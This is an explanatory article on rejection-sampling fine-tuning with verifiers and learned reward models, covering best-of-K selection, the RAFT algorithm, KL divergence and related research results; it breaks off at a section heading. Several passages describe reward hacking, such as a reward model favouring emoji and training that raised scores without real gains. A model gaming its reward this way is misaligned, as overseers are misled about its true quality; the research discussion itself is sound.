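# Rejection-sampling fine-tuning with a learned reward model

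## Fine-tuning a model on its own selected answers

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning improves a generative AI model by training it on a selection of its own outputs. Developers draw several answers to each prompt from the model, keep the ones that pass some selection rule, and train the model further on those. They can then repeat the process with the improved model. For a mathematics problem or a piece of code, a simple program called a verifier can decide what to keep by comparing the answer with a key or running tests. A condolence letter or a bedtime story has no answer key, so developers use a second model, called a reward model, which is trained on people's choices between answers and gives each answer a numerical score.

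### Answers as draws from a distribution

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of each token in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, given the prompt. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible answers to any prompt. The answer a user sees is one draw from this distribution, and a second draw will usually be different.

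How much the sampled answers differ depends on the temperature, T. The sampling software raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.8 and the only alternative 0.2, or odds of 4 to 1. At T = 0.5 the odds become 16 to 1, and the more likely token is chosen 94% of the time. At T = 2 the odds fall to 2 to 1, or 67%. As T approaches zero, the probability of the more likely token approaches one. Choosing among answers requires some variety, so the temperature matters a good deal here. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, chose their temperatures by experiment, using 0 when the model had one attempt at a problem and 0.7 when it had a hundred.

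Supervised fine-tuning changes the model's probability distribution, whereas temperature only changes how the software draws from it. Developers take a set of prompts with example answers and adjust the model's parameters to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the example text. An answer with a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.3; if training raises the probability to 0.2, the loss falls to 1.6. Because probabilities sum to one, making the example answers more likely makes other answers less likely overall. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training also changes its answers to prompts outside the training set, which is the purpose of fine-tuning.

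Training too long on the same examples is a problem for any method built on sampling. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems for 100 passes through the data. Its accuracy with a single guess more or less kept improving, but the chance that at least one of a hundred guesses was right peaked within the first few passes and then fell, because the model had become overconfident and its guesses covered fewer of the possible solutions.

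### The loop with a verifier

One of the problems in that collection, known as GSM8K, concerns a woman named Beth who bakes four batches of cookies, two dozen to a batch, for 16 people to share equally. Each person gets 6. Suppose a developer draws four solutions from a model:

- 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, which is 96 cookies; 96 ÷ 16 = 6.
- 2 × 12 = 24 cookies per batch; 4 × 24 = 96; 96 ÷ 16 = 6.
- 4 × 12 = 48 cookies; 48 ÷ 16 = 3.
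- 4 + 2 = 6.

A verifier that compares the final number with the answer key drops the third solution and keeps the other three, including the nonsensical fourth. Cobbe and colleagues noted such false positives in their own data. The developer then fine-tunes the model on these three solutions and those kept for thousands of other problems, which makes the model more likely to produce similar solutions.

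Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, ran this loop on GSM8K and called it "Rejection sampling Fine-Tuning". They first fine-tuned a model on the human-written solutions, then used it to generate 100 solutions per training problem at temperature 0.7. They discarded solutions with a wrong final answer or a wrong calculation, and kept one of the remaining solutions for each distinct list of equations. They then added these to the human-written solutions and trained the original pretrained model on the combined set. This raised the test accuracy of LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta, to 41.7%, compared with 35.9% when it was trained on the human-written solutions alone.

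On average, 53 of the small model's 100 solutions were correct, but only about five of those were distinct. The larger LLaMA-33B got 89 right, with fewer than three distinct, and its score did not improve, going from 54.6% before the procedure to 54.5% after. When the researchers pooled solutions from several models, LLaMA-7B reached 49.3%. The variety of correct solutions seems to have mattered more than their number.

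The loop is still in use. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a vision-language model for agents in the physical world, uses it between two stages of reinforcement learning. Its developers sampled four lines of reasoning per question, filtered them, and favoured questions on which the remaining answers agreed. This produced about a million training examples.

The word "verifier" can confuse readers of the older papers. Cobbe and colleagues used it for a trained model that estimated the probability that a solution was correct, which is closer to what people now call a reward model.

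### Where the name comes from

In statistics, rejection sampling is an exact procedure. A statistician wants draws from a target distribution that is hard to sample directly, and has a simpler "proposal" distribution that is easy to sample. She draws from the proposal and accepts each draw y with probability

target(y) / (M × proposal(y)),

where M is a constant large enough to keep the ratio from exceeding one. Say the proposal gives answers A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and the target is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. With M = 1.6 she accepts every A and a quarter of the Bs. A hundred draws leave her with about 50 As and 12 or 13 Bs, which is the mix she wanted. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a tutorial, credits the general idea to John von Neumann in 1951.

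A loop that keeps every answer the verifier passes is rejection sampling in the strict sense. The proposal is the model, the target is the model's own distribution restricted to answers that pass, and the acceptance probability is always one or zero. Keeping the highest-scoring of K answers is different because whether an answer survives depends on the others sampled with it, and there is no random acceptance step. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) applies the strict accept-or-reject procedure to language models and notes that Anthropic and Meta had been using "rejection sampling" to mean picking the top scorers, a looser usage that has persisted.

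### Making a reward model

A reward model is trained on people's choices between answers. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with a model that offered two replies at each turn. The worker picked the more helpful and honest reply, and the conversation continued from there. Each pick yields a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. These labels are noisy. When Anthropic's researchers judged a sample of the pairs themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

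To turn choices into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves for ranking players from the results of their matches. It gives each item a positive strength, and the probability that one item beats another is its strength divided by the sum of the two. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the step from there to reward models. Write each strength as e raised to the power of a score, and the probability that a person prefers answer A, with score a, to answer B, with score b, becomes

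P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b))).

If the scores are equal, the probability that a person picks A is 0.5. If A scores 1 higher, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. If A scores 2 higher, it is about 0.88.

The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives to the person's choice. Suppose the reward model scores A one point above B. If the person chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the person chose B, it is −ln 0.27 = 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss over all the pairs. A pair the model got wrong has more influence on the scores than a pair it got right, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference is larger (0.73 versus 0.27 in size in this example). Developers usually make the reward model from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next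 token with one that outputs a single number.

Bai and colleagues tested the resulting probabilities on pairs they had held out of training. For a reward model trained only on helpfulness data, the probabilities closely matched people's choices. Accuracy dropped when both answers in a pair had high scores. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its open chat models, reports a similar pattern. Its helpfulness reward model picked the same answer as the human judges in 81% of helpfulness pairs where the judges had called one answer significantly better, and in 55% of those where they saw a negligible difference or were unsure.

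The formula contains only the difference a − b, so adding 10 to both scores leaves every predicted probability the same. Because people compare only answers to the same prompt, the amount added could be different for every prompt without changing the fit to the data. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, put this in terms of identifiability, saying that pairwise choices can determine only differences in reward. So if a reward model gives a limerick 2.0 and a cover letter 0.5, the limerick is not necessarily the better piece of work. One network produces both scores, so they may be somewhat related, but nothing in the training data puts them on a common scale. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, gave this as one of their reasons for ranking answers separately within each prompt.

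### Picking the best answer, and training on it

The simplest way to use a reward model is to leave the language model unchanged, sample K answers to each question, score them all, and show the user the highest-scoring one. This is best-of-K at answer time. If a model gives a good answer to some question one time in ten, and the reward model always scores good answers above bad ones, then best-of-8 gives a good answer with probability 1 − 0.9^8, or 57%. It requires eight times the sampling for every question, plus the scoring, and users wait longer. Anthropic's crowdworkers complained that the best-of-K version of the assistant (K was usually 16) slowed them down, and the company raised their pay to compensate.

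Fine-tuning on the selected answers moves the work of sampling and scoring K answers into training. The developer runs best-of-K once over a large set of prompts, then uses supervised fine-tuning to pull the model's ordinary distribution toward that of the selected answers. Afterwards the model needs only one draw per question and no reward model. However, the trained model only approximates best-of-K and has to generalize to prompts it never saw in training. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) states that one round of training a model to imitate best-of-K can at most match best-of-K from the starting model. A second round starts from the improved model. In the example, that model would give a good answer 57% of the time, and best-of-8 from there would succeed in 99.9% of cases. These figures assume that training copies the selected answers perfectly and that the reward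 model never makes mistakes, and the second assumption is especially poor for matters of taste.

It helps to have a measure of how far all this moves the model. The usual one is the KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler) between the trained model's distribution of answers, p, and the starting model's, q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) × ln(p(y) / q(y)),

summed over all possible answers y. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. In the example, treating "good" and "bad" as the only two answers, a move from 10% good to 57% good comes to about 0.67 nats. The measure is lopsided in a useful way, as Dong and colleagues point out: it grows large when the trained model often produces answers that the starting model almost never would. Best-of-K can multiply the probability of any one answer by at most K, so its divergence from the starting model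 cannot exceed ln K, which is 4.2 nats for K = 64.

Two more terms come from reinforcement learning, the main alternative to this method. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) repeatedly draws answers from the current model, scores them, and shifts the model toward the higher-scoring ones in steps of limited size. A KL penalty discourages the model from drifting far during training by lowering the score by a multiple of the KL divergence between the current model and the starting model.

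Researchers used learned reward models to select answers before they fine-tuned models on the selected answers. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) built a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that answered questions with the help of a web browser. They used "rejection sampling" to mean best-of-K at answer time, with K at 4, 16 or 64. People preferred the model's best-of-64 answers to its single answers 68% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from a version trained with PPO against the reward model. Anthropic's 2022 assistant also used best-of-K only to answer, and was trained with PPO. In 2023, *Llama 2* went further and fine-tuned the model on the winning answers. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* still calls the technique "one of the most widely used yet least documented methods" in its field. RAFT (Reward rAnked FineTuning), also from 2023, is among the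 few papers to set it out as an algorithm, with repeated rounds of best-of-K selection and fine-tuning.

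## The RAFT algorithm and its first tests

RAFT was the first full statement of rejection-sampling fine-tuning with a reward model instead of a verifier. Dong and colleagues proposed it in 2023 as a simpler substitute for PPO. PPO was then the standard way to train a language model against a reward model, but it had a reputation for being unstable and hard to tune. They tested RAFT on a 7-billion-parameter chatbot and an image generator. Newer models have long since overtaken both, so the scores below are of historical interest. The researchers showed that sampling, ranking and ordinary supervised fine-tuning could raise the reward model's score about as much as PPO did.

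### One round

Each round of RAFT goes as follows:

1. Draw b prompts from the training set.
2. Sample K answers to each prompt from the current model, at a chosen temperature.
3. Score every answer with the reward model and keep the highest-scoring answer to each prompt.
4. Fine-tune the current model on the b answers that remain, using the usual cross-entropy loss.

The next round starts from the fine-tuned model, and the developer repeats the process until the average score levels off. Dong and colleagues considered a run finished once the score had stayed at about the same level for three rounds in a row.

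In their main run, b was 2,048 and K was 32, so each round produced 65,536 answers. The researchers kept 2,048 of these and made two training passes over them before sampling again. A run took 10 to 12 rounds, so the model learned from fewer than 25,000 selected answers.

The setting b controls how much training the model gets before it generates new answers, and K controls how strict the selection is. Raising the temperature is useful only up to a point, because at temperatures above 1 the small model in this test could start to produce random symbols. The researchers advised reading the answers selected in the first round and using the highest temperature at which they still look sensible.

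RAFT's steps run one after another, so only one model has to be in memory at a time. The developer loads the language model to write the answers, swaps it for the reward model to score them, then reloads the language model to fine-tune it. PPO interleaves these jobs and normally needs four models in memory at once: the model being trained, a frozen copy of the starting model for the KL penalty, the reward model, and a critic, a network that predicts the final score of an unfinished answer.

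The separation also lets the answers come from another model. Dong and colleagues trained GPT-Neo-2.7B, a small open model, on its own selected answers, and its average score rose from −1.23 to 0.210. When they trained it on answers selected from the larger LLaMA-7B instead, the score reached 0.739.

### Why use several rounds

A developer who wants better training examples could simply raise K. Dong and colleagues gave a bound that explains why this soon stops paying. If all the scores lie in a range of width B, then

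average score of best-of-K ≤ average score of a single draw + B × √(ln K / 2).

The bound is very loose, since from K = 8 upward its last term is larger than B, and no selection could gain more than B. But the gain does grow slowly with K. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 8 draws is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 32 is 2.07 above it. The best of 1,024 takes 32 times as much sampling as the best of 32 and is only about 3.2 above the mean.

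Repeating the process avoids this problem. The best of eight answers, each already the best of eight, is the best of 64. So if fine-tuning copied the selected answers perfectly, two rounds with K = 8 would match best-of-64 with only 16 draws per prompt, and four rounds would match best-of-4,096 with 32. In practice, fine-tuning falls far short, as the dialogue results show.

### The dialogue test

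For the chatbot, Dong and colleagues used LLaMA-7B and HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of crowdworkers' choices between pairs of replies. They first fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 112,000 of the preferred replies, then used the fine-tuned model as the starting point for both RAFT and PPO. Their reward model, built on the 3-billion-parameter Open-LLaMA, scored the crowdworkers' preferred reply higher in 75.8% of held-out pairs.

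They reported two main measures. One was the average score that this reward model gave to answers on 4,608 held-out prompts. The other was perplexity, which is e raised to the average cross-entropy loss per token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing evenly among four. They computed perplexity on about 6,000 held-out replies that people had preferred, to check that training had not damaged the model's fluency.

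| Model | Average score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, untrained on this data | −0.435 | 4.781 |
| Starting model | 0.772 | 3.781 |
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.1 | 2.077 | 4.156 |
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.05 | about 2.16 | 4.469 |
| RAFT, K = 8, temperature 1 | 2.143 | 3.921 |
| RAFT, K = 32, temperature 1 | 2.294 | 4.031 |

RAFT with K = 32 had the highest score of these, and its perplexity rose less than PPO's. Its lead of 0.217 over the first PPO model is modest, since by the Bradley-Terry formula a person would prefer RAFT's answer about 55% of the time. With K = 8, RAFT scored slightly below the PPO model with the weaker penalty. PPO may also be the better choice for someone who wants only a small change to the model, since RAFT's advantage in perplexity appeared only at scores above about 1.85.

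A bigger problem is that the reward model used to select RAFT's training answers was also used to measure the main result. A higher average score shows that the optimization worked, but it is much weaker evidence that the answers improved, especially as this reward model ranked about one pair of replies in four differently from people. The trained model's average even exceeded 1.873, the reward model's average score for the replies people had preferred in the original data. Dong and colleagues knew of this danger. An earlier reward model of theirs had given high scores to emoji, and in a side experiment, long training against a weaker reward model lowered the scores that a stronger one gave the answers.

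So the human comparisons matter more than the scores. Seven judges compared answers to 100 held-out prompts without knowing which model wrote each one. Against PPO with the 0.1 coefficient, RAFT won 66 times, lost 14 and tied 20. Against PPO with 0.05, it won 44, lost 32 and tied 24. The researchers also asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to judge every pair twice, with the order switched the second time. It favoured RAFT by 65 to 32 and by 69 to 28, with three ties each time.

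With only 100 prompts, a split at least as uneven as 44 to 32 would occur about one time in five even if the judges had no real preference. The 66 to 14 result is far too lopsided to be luck, but RAFT's answers were also 22% longer on average than that PPO model's, and some judges may have favored longer answers. The researchers interpreted the extra length as extra detail.

The training setup also put PPO at a disadvantage. To fit PPO into memory, the researchers used low-rank adapters, which freeze the model's original weights and train small matrices added to them, while RAFT updated all the weights. The researchers tried three KL coefficients and two learning rates for PPO but kept the software's default sampling settings. But RAFT could have used a better reward model. A 13-billion-parameter version agreed with people on 81.7% of pairs, but the researchers didn't use it because PPO ran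 out of memory with it, even on eight 48-gigabyte graphics processors.

For all these reasons, it would be reasonable to discount the exact margin, but the direction of the result has held up better. In an outside test with GPT-4 as the judge, *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) found RAFT ahead of PPO on all three combinations of model and data. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Wei Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found RAFT competitive with PPO on reasoning tasks.

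RAFT was also faster than PPO. Averaged over three runs, it took 5 hours with K = 8, 6.05 hours with K = 16 and 7.05 hours with K = 32. The fastest PPO configuration took 8.7 hours, even though it used adapters, which normally reduce the compute needed for training. Raising K from 8 to 32 quadrupled the number of answers in each round but added only 41% to RAFT's total time, partly because the runs with K = 8 needed 15 to 18 rounds to level off.

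### How close the trained model gets to best-of-K

At a temperature of 0.85, raising K from 8 to 16 to 32 took the final score from 2.180 to 2.251 to 2.329, with no change in perplexity. This is about what the slow growth of best-of-K would lead one to expect. The temperature results are stranger. For these runs Dong and colleagues also reported the average best-of-K score from the starting model, which is the quality of the examples that the first round trains on:

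| K | Temperature | Best-of-K from the starting model | Trained model, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.7 | 3.41 | 2.198 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 2.91 | 2.180 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 2.48 | 2.143 |
| 32 | 1.0 | 3.43 | 2.294 |

Raising the temperature makes the typical sample score lower, and here it also lowered the score of the best of eight, from 3.41 to 2.48 at the start of training. The final model scored only 0.055 lower.

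None of the trained models matched best-of-K sampling from its own starting model. In the main run, best-of-32 sampling from the starting model had an average reward of 3.43. Single answers averaged 0.772 before training and 2.294 after the final round, so training closed 57% of the gap. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the remaining difference of about 1.14 corresponds to a person preferring the best-of-32 answer about three times in four. If the model had copied the selected answers perfectly, it would have reached 3.43 after the first round and passed it in the second.

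This is probably partly because an answer often wins for reasons peculiar to its prompt, such as a well-chosen example or a lucky guess at what the person wanted. Fine-tuning can teach the model traits that the winning answers share, perhaps a warmer tone or more concrete advice, which also help on new prompts, but the advantages peculiar to one prompt don't transfer. Dong and colleagues did find that the model generalized less well at the lowest temperature, scoring much lower on held-out prompts than on training prompts. They suggested that the greater variety at higher temperatures helps the model generalize, which would explain why the worse examples did so little harm.

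The variety of the trained model's answers also depended on temperature. After training with K = 8, the share of distinct word pairs in the model's output was 0.230 at a temperature of 0.7 and 0.263 at 1.0, compared with 0.250 for the starting model. The main run therefore used a temperature of 1.0, although the run at 0.85 with the same K scored slightly higher.

A developer who can generate 32 answers to every question would therefore get a higher score by choosing the best of the starting model's answers than by fine-tuning it. The two methods can also be combined. Throughout one of the K = 8 runs, the best of 8 answers from the current model scored higher than its average single answer, and both scores rose together.

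### Adding a KL term to the ranking

RAFT has an optional setting meant to keep the model near its starting point. Before ranking, the developer subtracts a penalty from each answer's score:

adjusted score = r(x, y) − β × ln(p(y|x) / q(y|x)).

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, p and q are the current and starting models' probabilities for that answer, and β is the KL coefficient. The average of the logarithm over many answers from the current model estimates the KL divergence.

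Suppose answer A scores 2.0 and has a log ratio of 15, while answer B scores 1.8 and has a log ratio of 3. Over an answer of 100 tokens, a log ratio of 15 nats means each token has become only about 16% more likely on average. With β = 0.01, the adjusted scores are 1.85 and 1.77, so A still ranks higher. With β = 0.1, they are 0.5 and 1.5, and the developer trains on B. In the first round the current model is the starting model, so every log ratio is zero and the penalty has no effect.

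Without the penalty, RAFT uses only the order of the scores, so their scale doesn't affect which answers it keeps, whereas PPO is sensitive to scale. With the penalty, the scale matters for RAFT too, because β sets how many points are subtracted from the score per nat. The developer also has to run each answer through both the current and the starting model to get the probabilities for the penalty.

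Dong and colleagues tested four values of the KL penalty coefficient β, with K = 8 and a temperature of 1. The final score was 2.143 without a penalty, 2.087 at β = 0.005, 2.038 at 0.01 and 2.029 at 0.1. Larger penalties kept the model closer to its starting point in KL divergence but did not improve fluency. Perplexity was 3.921 without the penalty and 3.953 at each of the other three values. PPO needs its KL penalty to keep the text fluent, but RAFT did not in these tests, so the researchers proposed adding the penalty only when there is a reason to limit how far the model moves.

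The penalty may not be dependable even for that purpose. Ahmadian and colleagues ran RAFT with K = 2 and much larger penalty coefficients, from 0.25 to 1, alongside RLOO, a reinforcement-learning method that learns from every sampled answer. RAFT scored lower than RLOO and moved further from the starting model. They blamed the penalty for disturbing the ranking RAFT relies on. The way RAFT applies the penalty also seems likely to be a weakness. The penalty affects only which of the K answers is selected, and with two answers, both may be far from what the starting model would write. The developer still trains on one of them, and the cross-entropy loss has no term to pull the model back.

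### The image tests

Dong and colleagues showed that the same loop works for images. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. Their two scorers were an aesthetic predictor, which rates how attractive an image is, and CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text.

The image model sometimes picked up the style a prompt asked for but left out the object. The RAFT paper used CLIP scores as the reward to correct this. After RAFT training, with one prompt per round, the sample images matched their prompts better. These images were chosen examples, so they show that RAFT can fix such cases but not how often it does.

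In the test with the aesthetic predictor, Dong and colleagues tried to restore Stable Diffusion 1.5's ability to make decent images of 256 by 256 pixels. Its developers had first trained Stable Diffusion at that size, but the model lost the ability after further training at larger sizes. Dong and colleagues used ten one-word prompts, such as "airplane", "cat" and "truck", and kept one image in 20. The average aesthetic score rose from 4.63 to 6.14, and the CLIP score, which was not used to select images, rose from 23.4 to 27.3. The CLIP increase is somewhat better evidence than the dialogue scores, but it is not fully independent because the aesthetic predictor is itself built on CLIP. Images for words outside the ten also improved.

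Dong and colleagues compared RAFT with DDPO, a reinforcement-learning method that treats each noise-removal step as a separate decision. They reported similar scores for the two, but on a single graphics processor RAFT took 8.4 minutes and DDPO took 415 minutes.

In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) compared DDPO, the method they had developed, with repeated fine-tuning on every image whose score passed a threshold. The prompts were 45 common animals, and an aesthetic predictor trained on 176,000 human ratings scored the images. For the same number of scored images, DDPO reached clearly higher aesthetic scores. They argued that selecting finished images ignores the steps that produced them, and that the usual training loss for diffusion models only approximates the likelihood that fine-tuning is supposed to raise.

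Both results can be right. Dong and colleagues measured the time it took to repair a model that had lost a skill, and a few good examples may be enough for that. Black and colleagues started from a model that already worked at its normal image size and measured how much each scored image could improve it. They also selected images by a fixed threshold instead of taking the best image per prompt. RAFT seems to be the faster way to restore a lost skill, but its near-tie with DDPO on that task is poor evidence that it would keep up with DDPO in improving a model that already works.

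## What changes when a learned score replaces a correctness check

RAFT differs from the verifier loop only in how it selects answers. This changes the distribution the model learns, and it lets in bad answers that a sound correctness check would keep out of the training data.

### What a verifier teaches

Suppose a model has three correct ways of solving a problem, which it produces 6%, 3% and 1% of the time, and it gets the problem wrong the other 90% of the time. A developer who keeps every correct sample ends up with the three solutions in the proportions 60%, 30% and 10%. The wrong answers disappear, and the correct ones keep their relative frequencies. If q(y) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y, and s is the share of its answers that are correct, the target is

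target(y) = q(y) / s for a correct answer, and 0 for a wrong one.

Sampling from a model and keeping only the correct answers gives the model's own distribution restricted to correct answers. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that, of all the distributions that give only correct answers, this one is closest to the starting model in KL divergence. The divergence is −ln s, where s is the model's chance of solving the problem. That is 2.3 nats for a problem the model solves 10% of the time and 0.1 nats for one it solves 90% of the time, so training against a verifier requires a much larger change on hard problems than on easy ones.

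Cross-entropy training on these samples minimizes KL(target‖model), which becomes large if the model gives too little probability to any solution in the target. Reinforcement learning with the same verifier in effect minimizes the reverse divergence, KL(model‖target), which penalizes wrong answers heavily but hardly penalizes the loss of a rare correct solution. Kruszewski and colleagues argue that this is why reasoning models produce less varied solutions after reinforcement learning. They worked on theorem proving, where some theorems may be provable only by an unusual approach.

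Developers often don't keep every correct sample, because easy prompts would dominate. With eight samples per prompt, a prompt that the model gets right 90% of the time contributes about seven examples, and one that it gets right 10% of the time contributes less than one. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which describes a weather-reporting agent, keeps at most two correct attempts per question, preferring those with fewer execution errors, then fewer turns, then shorter responses. This method ranks answers, but only those that have already passed the correctness check.

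### What best-of-K teaches

With a learned score, let F(y) be the share of the starting model's answers that score lower than y. For y to win, one of the K draws has to be y and the other K − 1 all have to score lower, which happens with probability F(y)^(K−1). Any of the K draws could be the winner, so

best-of-K(y) = K × q(y) × F(y)^(K−1).

The formula assumes that no two answers tie. With K = 8, the best answer becomes 8 times as likely as before, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes 3.8 times as likely, and a median answer becomes one-sixteenth as likely. An answer at around the 74th percentile stays as likely as before.

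It is easier to see the effect on groups of answers. By the earlier calculation for best-of-8 (1 − 0.9^8), the top tenth of answers goes from 10% of the model's output to 57% of the training data. The same calculation gives the other figures here:

| Answers, by score | Share of single draws | Share of training data, K = 8 | Share of training data, K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 1% | 7.7% | 27.5% |
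| Next 9% | 9% | 49.2% | 69.1% |
| Next 40% | 40% | 42.7% | 3.4% |
| Bottom half | 50% | 0.4% | almost none |

When training keeps the highest-scoring of K sampled answers to each prompt, raising K changes the distribution of the training data, which narrows toward whichever answer scores highest. With a verifier, sampling more answers only adds examples from the same distribution, because it accepts every correct answer. The narrowing is useful if the learned score distinguishes very good answers from good ones. If it doesn't, strong selection may lower true quality.

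Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that the best of K samples outscores a single fresh sample at most K/(K + 1) of the time. That limit is 89% for K = 8 and 98% for K = 64. In the WebGPT test, people preferred the best-of-64 answer only 68% of the time. Some of the gap arises because people judge inconsistently, but much of the gain in reward-model score probably didn't reflect an improvement that people could see.

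### How far the selected answers move

The formula for best-of-K also gives its KL divergence from the starting model. The log ratio for an answer y is ln K + (K − 1) × ln F(y). Averaged over winning answers, ln F(y) is −1/K, so

KL = ln K − (K − 1)/K.

The KL divergence between best-of-K sampling and the original model, ln K − (K−1)/K, is 1.20 nats for K = 8 and 2.50 for K = 32, somewhat below the limit of ln K. The formula does not depend on the prompt, so best-of-8 moves the model's answers by the same 1.20 nats whether the model handles the prompt well or badly. With a verifier, the distance depends on the model's success rate on that prompt.

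Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. It is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice in K draws. For example, if no answer has a probability above one in 100,000, the error at K = 8 is at most about 0.001 nats. Replies of several sentences usually meet this condition because their exact wording varies so much.

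The bound is loose for short answers. Suppose the model answers a question "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and the reward model prefers "yes". Best-of-K can at most make "yes" certain, which moves the model by ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the bound at K = 32 is 2.50 nats. A developer who used the bound to compare best-of-K with PPO on such questions would greatly overstate how far best-of-K had moved the model.

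### The reward that ranking implies

PPO with a KL penalty aims to maximize

average reward − β × KL(p‖q),

with p, q and β as before. The best possible p gives each answer a probability proportional to q(y) × exp(r(y)/β), where r(y) is the answer's score. A developer could sample from this distribution exactly by strict rejection sampling, accepting each draw with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible score. But with β = 0.5, an answer three points below the maximum would have a 0.25% chance of acceptance, so nearly all the sampling would go to waste. Rules that always keep a fixed share of the samples avoid this.

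Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, group such rules under the name GRAFT (Generalized Rejection sAmpling Fine Tuning). They showed that the answers these rules keep also solve a KL-regularized problem, but with a reshaped reward in place of the original one. If A(y) is the probability that the rule keeps answer y once the model has produced it, then

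reshaped reward / β = ln A(y).

For a verifier, the reshaped reward is zero for correct answers and minus infinity for wrong ones. For best-of-K, A(y) is F(y)^(K−1), so the reshaped reward is (K − 1) × ln F(y). The paper's prose gives K × ln F(y), but its general formula and its two-sample example both give a factor of K − 1, as does *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*.

With K = 8, the reshaped reward is −4.9 for a median answer, −0.74 at the 90th percentile, −0.07 at the 99th and zero at the top. It depends only on an answer's rank, which can help or hurt. Suppose a flaw in the reward model gives one strange answer a score of 20 when all the others score between 0 and 3. With β = 1, the ideal solution for the original reward would make that answer at least 24 million times more likely relative to the others. One round of best-of-8 can make it at most 8 times more likely than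 before, although further rounds can multiply the effect.

Suppose a model writes eight equally good thank-you notes whose scores differ by 0.01. Training on the original reward would leave the model almost unchanged on this prompt, but best-of-8 still selects the highest-scoring note and moves the model's answers by the full 1.20 nats. Random score differences should mostly cancel out over thousands of prompts, but they won't cancel out if the reward model consistently scores notes with, say, exclamation marks slightly higher.

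The implied problem already contains a KL term, so selection limits how far each round can move the model even when the developer adds no penalty. This may be part of why RAFT's text stayed fluent without one. The built-in limit is particularly convenient for diffusion models, because an explicit penalty would require the probability of a finished image, which is impractical to compute. However, the KL term measures distance from whichever model produced the samples, so it does not tie later rounds to the original model.

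A developer who wants weaker selection can lower K or keep more than one answer per prompt. Anil and colleagues' formula covers both options. Keeping the best two of eight answers instead of the best one lowers the top tenth's share of the training data from 57% to 38%, and keeping all eight removes the selection.

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that ranking and the original reward lead to exactly the same distribution only if the scores have a hard ceiling and become exponentially rarer below it. It also shows that, under simplifying assumptions about the model and the reward, the difference per token approaches zero as outputs get longer, but K has to grow exponentially with output length. At 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token answer would need K = e^10, or about 22,000. At the values of K that developers use, RAFT and PPO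 will generally have different targets even if they share a reward model.

### There is always a winner

A verifier can reject every answer to a prompt. If a developer draws eight samples and each has a 10% chance of passing, all eight fail 43% of the time, and the developer leaves that prompt out of the round. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), on training a model to rank recommended items, reports a larger loss. With eight samples for each of 6,000 prompts, only 1,940 prompts (32%) yielded an answer that passed.

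Best-of-K would have kept 6,000 answers. When all eight samples are bad, it keeps the least bad one, and the model trains on it just as it would on an excellent answer. If each sample has a 10% chance of being good, 43% of the training answers would be bad even with a perfect scorer.

How much the lack of a rejection option matters depends on the task. If all eight sampled proofs are wrong, training on the least wrong one still teaches the model to write wrong proofs. But the best of eight dull bedtime stories may still be better than what the model usually writes, so training on it could help. Best-of-K also keeps hard prompts in the data, whereas a verifier skews the data toward what the model can already do. For subjective tasks, then, having no rejection option is sometimes an advantage. It is a problem when an answer can be unacceptable, such as a condolence letter that gets the dead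 person's name wrong.

More sampling does not necessarily help. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) found that best-of-K let through more than twice as many unacceptable answers at K = 32 as at K = 1. They attribute this to hard prompts. When nearly all the answers are bad, extra draws presumably give the scorer more chances to overrate one.

With a verifier, the developer can stop sampling once an answer passes, which takes ten draws on average at a 10% success rate. An ordinary reward model provides no such stopping point, because the next draw could always score higher.

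### When bad answers pass

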